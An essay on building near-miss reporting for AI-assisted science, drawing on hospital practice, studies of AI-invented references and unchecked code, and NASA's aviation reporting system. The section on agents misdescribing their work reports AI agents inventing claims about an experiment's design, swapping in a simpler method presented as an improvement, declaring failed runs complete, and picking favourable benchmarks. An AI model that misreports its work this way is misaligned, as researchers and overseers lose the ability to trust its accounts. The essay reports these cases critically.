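# Designing near-miss reporting for AI-assisted scientific work

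## What counts as a near miss when AI assists research

A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but that somebody caught in time. Near-miss reporting means recording these errors and passing the records to people who can look for patterns. Pilots and hospital staff have done this for decades, reasoning that an error caught today often has the same causes as one that will get through next month. The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), a study of safety in university chemistry laboratories, treats near-miss data as a leading indicator because it is available before an accident, unlike counts of accidents and lost working time.

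AI systems now give scientists references, calculations, analysis code and bench instructions, some of which are wrong. A scientist who notices a mistake usually corrects it without telling anyone. A system for reporting such mistakes would have to persuade busy people to spend time on a problem they have already solved.

Many scientists use AI and could therefore report near misses. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, and nearly half reported using some form of AI every day. Only 7.2% used it rarely or never, but Hall noted in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the respondents came from online panels that may have over-represented frequent users. Reported adoption was lower in a 2026 poll by Nature, in which 34% of respondents said they never use AI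 tools.

### Harm, and the words for what comes before it

A research mistake can cause harm far from the person who made it. A false claim in a published paper misleads the readers who build on it. A wrong concentration or a faulty randomisation script wastes reagents, or kills animals in an experiment that could never have answered its question. Bad advice about mixing or heating can injure the person at the bench. Patients may suffer years later if a clinician acts on a false finding or a trial protocol carries a wrong dose. A chemical burn is obvious within seconds, but a false claim may go undetected for a decade or forever, so the absence of harm so far is weaker evidence in research than on a hospital ward.

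Hospitals have the most developed vocabulary for such events, based on a physical threshold, whether the event reached the patient. *Fix and forget or fix and report* (Hewitt and Chreim, 2015), an interview study in a Canadian teaching hospital, sets out the Canadian Patient Safety Institute's scheme. A near miss does not reach the patient, a no-harm incident reaches the patient but does no discernible harm, and a harmful incident reaches the patient and does harm. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) illustrates the threshold with two medication errors. If a nurse discovers the pharmacy's mistake while preparing to give the drug, that is a near miss. If the nurse hands the patient the wrong drug, an incident has occurred, even if the patient recognises the mistake and refuses the drug.

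The definitions have to depend on whether an error entered the work and whether it then did harm, because research has no single endpoint comparable to the patient in medicine. An error can reach a protocol, a data set, a co-author, a preprint or a reader, and harm can begin at any of these points.

An AI-suggested error is a wrong statement, reference, calculation, piece of code or instruction that an AI system produced for a research task. It becomes a near miss if it enters the work and could have caused harm, but a check stops it before it does. A check is any step that can stop an error, such as a test, a second reader or a control experiment. If a researcher discards the wrong answer before building anything on it, it counts as a rejected output rather than a near miss. If harm does occur, the event is an incident (hospitals also use "incident" for harmless events). A hazard is a condition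 that could lead to harm, whether or not anything has happened yet. For example, a laboratory has a hazard if researchers follow AI-generated instructions at the bench without a second person reading them first, even in a week when every answer is right.

### A tenfold dilution

In this invented case, a doctoral student wants to treat cultured cells with a drug at 10 micromolar, using a stock solution a thousand times stronger. She needs one microlitre of stock in each millilitre of final solution, but the AI assistant she consults gives ten, which makes the treatment ten times too strong. She copies the line into the next day's protocol. That evening she reads over the protocol, as her laboratory expects, but misses the mistake because the calculation is neatly laid out and ten microlitres is an ordinary volume to pipette. In the morning, the colleague preparing the plates remembers using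 far less of the same stock a month earlier and asks about the volume. They redo the calculation on paper, correct the protocol, check other protocols for the same line, and run the experiment.

The error began with the assistant's answer and entered the work when the student copied it. Her read-through was a check that missed the error, and the colleague's question was the check that caught it. Recovery meant correcting the line and searching for copies of it. A report that mentioned only the wrong answer would leave out most of what another laboratory could use, which is that the student missed the error when reading through a tidy calculation and the colleague caught it by remembering an earlier experiment.

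Small changes to the story would put it in a different category. If the student had seen at a glance that ten microlitres was too much and closed the window, the answer would have been a rejected output. If nobody had noticed, the cells might have died, and the laboratory would have lost its plates and some days of work. If it had then mistaken the deaths for an effect of the drug at 10 micromolar and published them, it would also have added a false claim to the literature. Such harm would make the case an incident, quite possibly one that nobody would ever recognise.

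An error can also go unnoticed and do no harm by luck, as when an incubator fails overnight and the laboratory throws out the plates and later starts again from a different protocol. Definitions differ on whether such a lucky escape is a near miss. *Practice, perceived barriers and motivating factors to medical-incident reporting*, a survey at a Ugandan referral hospital, counts an error as a near miss if it does no harm "because of chance or because it is intercepted". Grouping the two makes it harder to tell which checks worked and when every check failed. *Classification of patient-safety incidents in primary care* criticises the World Health Organization's scheme for providing no way to separate events that carried no risk from events in which a timely intervention prevented harm, and proposes a separate category for the latter. For AI-assisted research, it is more useful to count only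 intercepted errors as near misses and to record lucky escapes separately as no-harm incidents.

The lower boundary, between a near miss and a rejected output, matters more for the daily workload. One nurse told Hewitt and Chreim about picking up the wrong intravenous fluid on a hectic shift, noticing the mistake and putting it back. She had heard that this was a near miss and needed a report. "But we would drown in paperwork if we did that, right?" she said. Scientists who use AI would accumulate reports even faster. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT, and found that after about a third of requests, the scientists followed up by asking the system to clarify, check or revise its output. Many of those follow-ups presumably concerned wording or completeness and involved no error. Requiring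 a report for each would fill the reporting system with events from which nobody could learn much.

The boundary is harder to find when AI agents carry out a chain of steps themselves, because a person may never copy anything. Scientists interviewed for Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* discussed what they need to verify, including which methods an agent used and which files it opened in a delegated data analysis. One workable reading is that an agent's error has entered the work once it has changed a file, data set or instrument setting that a later step relies on. If an agent writes a faulty line of code and fixes it before running anything, the error counts only as a rejected output.

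### Why the safer laboratory files more reports

With these terms fixed, the number of reports that a laboratory files is a product of four quantities:

reports = AI-assisted tasks × rate of consequential errors × catch rate × reporting rate

Consequential errors are those that enter the work and could cause harm, so rejected outputs stay out of the count. The catch rate is the share of consequential errors that checks stop before harm. The reporting rate is the share of caught errors that someone reports. Take two imaginary laboratories with the same amount of AI-assisted work and the same error rate of 2%:

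| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted tasks | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Consequential errors | 200 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 90% |
| Errors caught | 140 | 180 |
| Errors missed | 60 | 20 |
| Reporting rate | 5% | 30% |
| Reports filed | 7 | 54 |

Laboratory B files nearly eight times as many reports as the other laboratory but lets through a third as many errors. A dean who assumed that fewer reports mean fewer problems would praise the wrong laboratory, and Laboratory B's staff would learn to file fewer reports.

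The opposite assumption is no safer, because fifty-four reports could also come from a laboratory with A's habits and a much worse error rate. Such a laboratory would make about 1,540 consequential errors, catch about 1,080 of them, report 54 of those and miss about 460. An outsider would normally see only the report count from the table, and a count of 54 is consistent with missing either 20 errors or 460.

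Hospitals face the same problem. In *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, As'ad (2026) argues that a rise in the raw count of reported near misses can't show whether safety is deteriorating or staff are reporting more. His first remedy is to divide the count by the amount of work done, which gives near misses per 1,000 patient-days on a ward, per 10,000 doses in a pharmacy, or per 1,000 specimens in a laboratory. His framework is conceptual and uses a synthetic example instead of hospital data, but the arithmetic behind it is sound. To apply it, research laboratories would need to count AI-assisted tasks, and few do. Even a good denominator accounts only for the first term of the formula. Separating the other three takes evidence from outside the reporting system, such as an audit that searches a sample of finished work for uncaught errors.

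The formula also assumes that the rates don't depend on the kind of error, but they probably do. Subtle mistakes seem more worth reporting than glaring ones, but they also tend to go uncaught. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that the important failures of AI systems in ordinary work are subtle, plausible enough for users to overlook, and that fluent output gradually weakens the habit of checking. Their paper is a perspective piece and does not measure how common this is. If they are right, though, a laboratory's catch rate could fall while its staff grew more confident in the tool, and a drop in reports would look like an improvement.

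### How a corrected error disappears

After the correction, the protocol in the invented case gives one microlitre per millilitre, just as if the assistant had been right from the start. The student's chat history may still hold the wrong answer, but it doesn't record the copying or the colleague's question. An opinion piece on Apolitical, a website for public servants, describes the same problem in government offices, where a corrected error can leave no trace in the finished document. It cites an existing product, Draft One, as a partial remedy. Draft One drafts police reports from body-camera audio and lets agencies keep the original AI draft to compare with the final version.

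Published papers are no better as a record. *Researchers ‘not fully disclosing’ AI use, OUP survey reveals* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that nearly half of the journal authors surveyed by Oxford University Press did not acknowledge the full extent of their AI use. Readers of those papers cannot tell how much AI contributed, let alone where it made mistakes or who corrected them.

Near misses go unreported even though many scientists spend time checking AI output. Of the scientists in the Google survey who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter, one of the lead authors told Hall. Once they have caught an error, they would need only a few more minutes to write it up.

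Hewitt and Chreim studied why hospital staff often don't take the time to report safety problems they can solve on the spot. They interviewed 40 people at a Canadian hospital, most of them nurses and doctors, and found that most fixed the problem and forgot it. An educator described nurses who opened five or six alcohol swabs, found them all dry, eventually got a wet one and moved on. It took a different sort of nurse to ask why the swabs were dry. Interviewees said that nothing bad had happened, that the problem was a one-off, or that it happened so often that it was part of the job. These reasons would be familiar in a laboratory too. The study covers one department of one hospital and doesn't measure how often people fail to report, but it does show how they reason. A researcher who has an AI regenerate an answer until the code runs is doing much the same thing as the nurses who kept opening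 swabs.

When a caught error is recorded, the response may stop at the person involved. The Apolitical piece describes a July 2026 case in which the High Court recorded that submissions for the Crown Prosecution Service had cited two legal authorities that did not exist. The service said generative AI may have been the source. The false citations had passed from one document to another and gone unnoticed through an earlier stage of the case, but were identified before the main extradition hearing. The service then reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer. That review could show whether the lawyer had repeated the error, but not whether colleagues with the same tool and habits were about to make it.

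### Incentives, taxonomy and feedback

Anyone designing a reporting system for such catches must solve three problems. The first is incentives, because reporting takes time and can expose the reporter to blame, while strangers get most of the benefit. In the dilution case, the student would have to tell her supervisor that she had copied a number without verifying it. The National Research Council found that students and postdocs depend on the principal investigator for their advancement, which may make them less willing to raise safety concerns. It also found that punitive responses suppress or distort near-miss data. Reporter protection, a rule that limits how a report can be used against the person who files it, addresses the fear but not the time reporting takes.

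The taxonomy is the fixed set of categories used to code reports, and it determines which questions the reports can later be used to answer. As'ad proposes that hospitals code, among other things, how the event was detected (by a person, an alarm, the patient or chance) and its potential severity, meaning the harm the error could plausibly have caused if nobody had caught it. Neither is easy to code consistently. In the invented case, the colleague noticed the error only because she happened to have used the same stock a month before, so two coders could reasonably disagree about whether to record detection by a person or by chance.

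Feedback is the third problem. In a feedback loop, a report leads to an analysis, the analysis leads to a change, and the people who reported hear about the change. As'ad proposes measuring the share of near misses that lead to a corrective action within 90 days, because long delays make staff less willing to take part, but he adds that prompt action does not prove that harm has fallen. In AI-assisted research, the loop may have to reach the company that built the model as well as the laboratory, since an assistant that gets a dilution wrong for one student may get it wrong for others who ask the same thing. A working loop would raise the number of reports as more people find reporting worthwhile, but also lower it as the causes of the errors go away.

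## The AI errors researchers catch in references, code and analysis

Invented references are the easiest AI errors to count, because anyone can look up whether a publication exists. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI models produce them, searched for them in published papers, and asked researchers what they do when they find one.

### Invented references

Xu and colleagues asked 13 models to list 10, 20 or 30 publications at a time in each of 40 areas of computer science, then searched for every title in bibliographic databases and on the web. Half of the nearly 332,000 references extracted had no match. The share without a match ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek's model to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan, with GPT-5 at 50.92%. A manual check of 400 references classed as invalid confirmed 392 of them. A model that has to produce exactly 30 references may pad the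 list, so Xu and colleagues treat these rates as a controlled baseline and don't claim that errors are this common in ordinary use. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier.

The same models were poor at spotting bad references. Given 100 references, half of them invalid, they judged 38% correctly on average even with web search on, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Xu and colleagues used their own software to look for invalid references in 56,381 papers published at eight AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. The software flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, which sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking by hand. They confirmed 739 invalid references in 604 papers, or 1.07% of the papers checked. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. At the earlier rate,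 about 105 fewer of the 14,607 papers from 2025 would have had one.

AI may well explain much of that rise, but the study can't prove it, and people made citation errors long before chatbots existed. The same wrong title for a paper on a method called AugMix appeared in 16 papers. Xu and colleagues suspect it came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions, because the button returns that wrong title.

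Xu and colleagues' survey, with 94 valid responses, comes closest to the question of reporting. Of the 75 respondents who used AI in their research, 31 (41.3%) said they came across invented references often or very often. Asked what they do about a suspicious reference, 44.4% chose either checking it privately or ignoring it. Xu and colleagues class both answers as no action, but ignoring the reference may let an error through, while a private check may well catch the error and leave no record of it.

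Most respondents (91.5%) also held authors responsible for accurate citations, and only 2.1% placed the responsibility mainly on the developers of AI tools. People who see an invented reference as the author's problem have little reason to tell the developer about it. The sample is small, though, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. While 86.7% reported verifying references, 41.5% admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them. Authors also cannot count on peer review to catch what they miss. Of the 30 respondents who answered as reviewers, 76.7% did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one.

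### Newer models and tools that search

Models released in 2026 invent fewer references than older ones, but they still invent many. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages of published biomedical text and asked the models to supply it without searching the web. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of responses named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%. The test was hard because in 50 of the passages the missing reference was itself fabricated, so there may have been no real paper that fitted.

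Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, 10.2%, largely because it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. When it did answer, it invented the paper about one time in five. Declining is better than inventing a paper, but only two of the 26 models declined often.

A quick check would miss many of the remaining errors. When a model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the author list was still wrong nearly half the time. Typically the first author was right but the co-authors were invented. A researcher who clicked the link and saw the expected title would probably stop checking.

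Many researchers now use models that search before they answer. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three such models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash). Each model received the title and first author of 931 real papers and was asked for a complete entry in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists. The models fabricated 1.8% of fields, but only 50.9% of entries were entirely correct, mostly because fields were missing or partly wrong. Accuracy fell from 92.7% of fields for famous papers to 65.0% for recent ones, which suggests that the models relied on memory even when they could search. Comparing these results with those of Topaz and colleagues doesn't show how much searching reduces fabrication, because Rao and Callison-Burch told the models which paper to look for, while Topaz and colleagues left them to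 find one.

AI tools that search the web can also invent web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) examined the links supplied by ten systems, most of them from 2025 or earlier. Between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The rate was 10.7% for agents that search in many steps and write long reports, compared with 4.8% for ordinary search-enabled models. Google's agent, at 13.3%, accounted for most of that gap, while the rate for OpenAI's agent was 3.5%.

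The same researchers then gave three models a small program for testing links and let them correct their own answers. Dead links fell to under 1% for all three. Automatic checks like this could remove a large share of reference errors before a person sees them, which would turn potential near misses into rejected outputs. They wouldn't catch errors such as a link to a real page that doesn't support the claim.

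### What still gets into print

Published papers now contain more fabricated references than they did three years ago. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers that Topaz and other researchers published in The Lancet. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) also found an increase at a computing education conference, from 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Those numbers are small, and the 17 came from only seven publications.

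Everyone who might have caught these references missed them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), a study of preprints and journal papers, found that most non-existent references passed moderation and appeared online. It also found substantially higher rates of such references in papers by single authors and small teams than in papers by larger teams. One explanation is that co-authors catch some errors, as the colleague did in the dilution case. But people who write alone may rely more on AI, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

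### How researchers check code

Researchers can check a reference against an index of real publications, but they have no such index for an analysis script. They know at once if a wrong script crashes, but if it runs and returns a plausible number, someone has to doubt that number to catch the error.

O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 written accounts from researchers who program, nearly all of them in the United States. Each described one recent task, how they had used an AI tool for it, and how they had decided whether the output was acceptable. The 506 accounts with enough detail to classify mentioned these checks most often, along with two that were rare:

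| Check mentioned | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Looking at a plot | 16.2% |
| Using domain knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Automated tests | 2.8% |
| Review by another person | 2.0% |

Researchers ran code to check different things. One respondent ran it on two small mock data files with obvious right answers, which can catch errors in logic. Others only wanted the error message to go away, and in 31 of the 88 accounts of debugging, running the code was the only check respondents mentioned. Researchers were also less careful under pressure. One described usually reviewing code only after seeing whether it worked, and concluded, "I guess I am frequently running untested code."

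Respondents' self-rated confidence in their ability to evaluate the tool's output was not reliably associated with which checks they described or how many. It correlated with their confidence in the tool (0.33) and in doing the task unaided (0.30). Answers to a reporting-form question such as "How sure are you that this was checked properly?" would therefore mostly reflect people's opinions of the tool and of themselves. It would be better to ask which checks they ran.

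Respondents chose what to mention about one remembered episode, and some surely did more than they wrote down. O'Brien and colleagues asked how people accepted output, so the accounts don't give a count of errors caught. The survey also ran in July and August 2025, when only 1.4% of these respondents named Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as their main tool. An agent can write and run tests for its own code, which moves some of the checking from the researcher to the agent.

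A second person is rarely involved, and this affects reporting. If the researcher who asked for the code is also the only one who checks it, nobody else knows about an error, so any report has to come from the person with the most reason to be embarrassed by it.

### When an agent misdescribes its own work

Agents also give wrong accounts of what they did. On September 3, 2026, a researcher was preparing a paper with the help of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that was also a subject of the study. According to *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the model reported the numbers in the tables accurately but made up three claims about how the experiment was designed, and its tone was the same for both. It acknowledged the fabrications only after the researcher noticed inconsistencies, didn't accept its assurances, and went back to the source documents.

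If any of those claims had already entered the draft, this was a near miss. It is unusually well documented, with a session number and a preserved transcript, because the author was writing about that model's reliability.

Agents also overstate their results. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had a chain of AI agents attempt four machine-learning papers from idea to manuscript, using models from 2025. Three attempts failed. In one of them, the agent hit time limits with 1% of the training done, replaced the method it was meant to test with a simpler one, and presented the change as an improvement in efficiency. The agents also tended to declare success when they had obviously failed. Even the one successful paper needed a round of editing by the human researchers to tone down optimistic claims.

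Four attempts are too few to estimate a rate, but a larger test found a similar pattern. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a benchmark of 97 complete scientific workflows, of which the best systems finished only 20. When the benchmark's developers ran Claude Code with ten different models, three quarters of the failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete. A researcher who read only that message would have accepted most of the failures. The best models available now are newer, and they may report failures more accurately or fail less often.

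Sometimes agents catch the errors themselves. Gusev and Bernal Neira set groups of agents to work on open-ended research, mostly with the newer models Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. In one project, the agents built software to produce mathematical bounds, with certificates that a separate program could check. They first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems. In a later audit, an agent found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents repaired the program, withdrew the claim and rechecked the old records, which left 188 accepted bounds. A new run then certified 203.

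None of the bounds was false, but the justification for many of them had been invalid. The agents also kept the old records, so an outsider can see the error, the check that caught it and the correction. These records contain most of what a near-miss report needs, and no person had to write them. Gusev and Bernal Neira say that agents found every error they know of in this body of work before any person looked at it. But they have reviewed only part of the material, so they can't say how many errors the agents missed.

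The finished paper may be the worst place to look for such errors. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) cites an evaluation by Luo and colleagues, who found that two automated research systems picked favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused metrics and selected results after the fact. These problems were easy to overlook in the paper alone, and detecting them required the logs and the code. A report about an agent's error will therefore be much more useful with the log attached.

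### At the bench

Researchers also use AI-written code to control laboratory equipment. In 49 of the accounts that O'Brien and colleagues classified (9.7%), the task involved computing systems or hardware, a category that includes controlling instruments for experiments. Unlike a faulty plotting script, which can be rerun without loss, a faulty instrument script may use up a sample before anyone sees the output, so running the code to check it may catch the error too late.

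Experiments can also expose AI errors. Mo cites a 2025 study that compared predictions by AlphaFold3, Google DeepMind's model of molecular structure, with 74 experimental structures of receptors from one large family. The model got the overall shape of the receptors right but often misplaced the small molecules that bind to them. A chemist who designed a compound around such a prediction might learn of the error only when the compound failed to bind, and could easily blame the compound rather than the prediction.

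Some AI suggestions have not yet undergone any such check. Besides their theoretical work, the agents run by Gusev and Bernal Neira proposed eight experimental programmes in catalysis, but nobody has carried out the experiments. Other agents can review the reasoning, but Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a mechanical check can't replicate a physical experiment.

### How many planted errors reviewers find

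Researchers can measure how well a check works by planting errors and counting how many it finds. In the controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira summarise, peer reviewers found only a quarter to a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had inserted into a manuscript, and training helped little.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) ran a similar test on AI reviewers. He planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. The errors covered statistics, measurement, causal inference and other categories. Eleven AI systems or configurations reviewed the papers, and another AI model judged whether their comments matched the planted errors. The best, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, found 71 of the 100 errors. The worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

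These results don't show that AI reviewers are twice as good as human ones, because no person reviewed Litvak's papers and he chose how difficult the errors were. He discarded his first set of errors because the models found them too easily. He also didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to find its 71 errors, and nobody knows how many of the other comments were correct. An author who has to read about fifty comments per paper may start to skim them.

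The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting all measures, and no system flagged their absence. If the eleven systems had missed errors independently, their individual scores imply that fewer than 1 error in 5,000 would have gone undetected, but 7 in 100 did. Some errors are hard for all of these systems to detect, and adding more systems of the same kind won't catch them. Reports of omissions that people noticed would therefore be especially useful.

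### The missing catch rate

Litvak could calculate a catch rate because he knew how many errors there were. The number of real AI errors in research is unknown, and none of these studies measures how often people or their tools catch consequential ones before they do harm.

References come closest to allowing an estimate of the catch rate in the reporting formula. The 2026 models that Topaz and colleagues tested invented about a third of the references they were asked for, yet the Lancet audit found a fabricated reference in only one paper in 277. Researchers catching the errors is only one possible explanation for this gap. Many researchers may never ask a model for references without letting it search, and others may throw out the bad ones at a glance, which would make them rejected outputs. The audit will also have missed some. Each of these would produce the same gap whether the catch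 rate was high or low. For code and analysis, there isn't even an equivalent of the audit's figure, because nobody has a list of correct analyses to compare the published ones with.

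## Aviation's confidential reporting system

If a team catches an error but tells nobody outside the team, other teams can still make the same error. In October 1974, for example, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountaintop. The airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake on the same approach and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

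The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since April 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) lists four founding principles: reporting is voluntary, confidential and non-punitive, and the host organization is independent. Railways, hospitals and fire services have since built systems on the same model, and SAFE, a new channel for reporting AI flaws, borrows from it. In aviation, an "incident" is an event short of an accident, so many of the incidents ASRS collects are near misses or hazards.

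### From report to alert

In a report from April 2024, a pilot described getting a collision-avoidance alert while landing at Reagan National Airport in Washington. A helicopter was about 300 feet below the plane. The crew adjusted the descent, passed over it and landed normally. Controllers had never mentioned the helicopter, and the pilot asked for better separation between landing aircraft and helicopters flying along the river. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, later reprinted the report in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026).

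A pilot can send such a report straight to NASA, online or on paper, or file it with an airline that forwards a copy. NASA estimates in its 2025 *Supporting Statement* that a report takes about 30 minutes to complete. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how urgent it is and whether it needs full analysis. Hooey notes in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* (2021) that all the analysts have at least ten years' experience as aircrew, controllers, dispatchers or mechanics. If the first officer or a controller has also reported the event, the analysts combine the accounts into one record.

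Because reports arrive with names, an analyst can phone the reporter to clear something up. The name is on a detachable identification strip, which NASA stamps with the date and returns to the reporter as a receipt, keeping no copy. Analysts also delete anything in the narrative that could identify a person or company, and NASA eventually destroys the original report. Deciding what to delete takes expertise, because the details that identify a flight may also explain what went wrong. Until 1995, according to the FAA's guide to the data, the database left out even the make and model of the aircraft.

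Analysts assign codes from the ASRS taxonomy to reports that get full analysis. After a second check, the narrative and codes go into a public database. Urgent hazards take a faster route. In one case that Hooey describes, a crew reported that an arrival chart gave an altitude of 2,000 feet instead of 3,000. NASA can't order anyone to make such a fix, but it alerted the chart's publisher. The publisher admitted missing the figure in a revision, issued a change notice and promised corrected charts within two weeks.

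The Aviation Safety Reporting System cannot write back to reporters after removing their names, so it gives feedback publicly, mainly through *CALLBACK*, a monthly newsletter of report excerpts that gets over 1.5 million reads a year.

### What a pilot gains by filing

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an advisory circular, describes two protections for people who file reports. The first limits how the FAA can use the reports. The FAA will not seek them from NASA, and a federal regulation bars it from using them, or information derived from them, in enforcement. Reports of crimes and accidents are exceptions. NASA refers reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, without removing the names.

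The other protection is a waiver of penalties, which matters when the FAA learns of a violation from some other source. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate (the licence to fly) if all four of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
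- No FAA enforcement action has found the pilot in violation during the five years before the event.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when he or she became aware of it or should have.

The returned strip proves that the pilot met the last condition. The FAA says it grants the waiver because filing indicates "a constructive attitude", which tends to prevent future violations. The waiver is more limited than NASA's term "immunity" might suggest, because the finding of a violation stands and would count against the pilot under the third condition for the next five years. A pilot can file any number of reports but can't keep relying on the waiver.

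Air traffic controllers fall outside the waiver and have their own protected programme. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that after this programme began, controllers' reports rose from about 1% of ASRS intake to about 10% in 2010 and 2011. Controllers could already write to ASRS before then, so the rise suggests that protection encourages reporting. But NASA had also started to receive copies of reports filed under the new programme, so controllers had to file only once, and the figures can't separate this effect from that of feeling safer.

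### Why NASA runs it

The FAA launched its reporting programme in April 1975 and signed an agreement that August for NASA to receive and analyse the reports. The FAA reasoned that people would report more if the agency that could punish them never saw the raw reports. NASA had researchers who studied human error in aviation, and it had no power to fine or ground anyone. The FAA pays for the system, and NASA spends about $3 million a year on the contract for processing reports. As of the 2021 circular, nobody had breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

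Airlines would also have been poor hosts. They can discipline their staff, and the United warning in 1974 never left the company. Yet NASA expects airlines to forward 107,100 of the roughly 126,000 ASRS reports it receives each year, or 85%. Many airlines run their own protected programmes. A committee of managers, union representatives and the regulator reviews each report, and the airline can't base discipline on an accepted report. An AI proposal that copied only the independent host would therefore leave out the employer, which most reporters deal with first.

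### Two million reports and a few analysts

ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It now generally receives more than 10,000, although the count for February 2026 was 8,846. The total has passed 2.3 million, and NASA has issued over 8,150 safety alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports.

Most reports get only a first reading. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, a page of notes on the data, less than 20% enter the database. NASA keeps only a broad categorisation of the rest. Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, told InvestigateWest that about ten part-time experts reviewed the reports and that funding had been flat since 1997.

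A rough calculation shows why only some reports get full analysis. Having two people read each of 126,000 reports a year means 252,000 readings. If each takes five minutes, that is 21,000 hours, or the work of about eleven full-time analysts, before anyone phones a reporter or codes a narrative. The $3 million contract comes to about $24 per report. One commenter on NASA's 2025 filing recommended using language models to summarise reports, while another warned that any automation that couldn't guarantee anonymity would probably harm safety. NASA replied that it and the FAA were considering better processing techniques if resources allowed.

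A reporting system for research might receive far fewer reports than aviation's, but it would need a wider range of experts to review them. A retired airline captain can understand most of what other airline pilots write. In research, a statistician can't judge whether ten microlitres of a drug stock is a dangerous amount, and a cell biologist may not see why a randomisation script is wrong.

### What the reports can't measure

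NASA warns users of its *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports. Even honest accounts can be wrong. The FAA notes that senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures. Filing is also voluntary, and some people file mainly to protect themselves after breaking a rule. NASA then selects which reports to analyze fully, and it has processed every report on certain topics of interest to the FAA, such as drones and hazardous materials. For reasons like these, the FAA advises against using the data to determine distributions or trends.

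Reagan National shows how far the counts can mislead. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided with a regional jet approaching the airport's runway 33, killing 67 people. The NTSB then gathered earlier records of airplanes and helicopters coming close to each other near the airport:

| Source | Period | Events | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS reports | 1988–2024 | 33 | 0.9 |
| Pilots' reports to airline programmes | February 2020–October 2024 | 85 | 17.9 |
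| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013–March 2024 | 90 | 8.2 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019–February 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 | about 4,700 |
| Radar: within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically | October 2021–December 2024 | 85 | about 26 |

Some of the 15,214 events were not near misses, because controllers can allow pilots to keep clear of each other by sight. The narrowest radar category is a fairer comparison, and its rate is still almost thirty times that of ASRS. Some of the gap may arise because most reports never reach the searchable database. The Army's zero in the table is not reassuring, because pilots from one of its helicopter battalions flew there routinely and hadn't reported anything.

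The narratives were much more informative than the counts. The NTSB read thirteen of the ASRS reports individually and found accounts of helicopters above their permitted altitude, of one controller covering two positions, and of conflicts on the approach to runway 33. This fits the view of Charles Billings, one of the system's designers, that the value of such reports comes from carefully studying what people wrote. The pattern was easier to see after the crash, when investigators knew which airport to search for.

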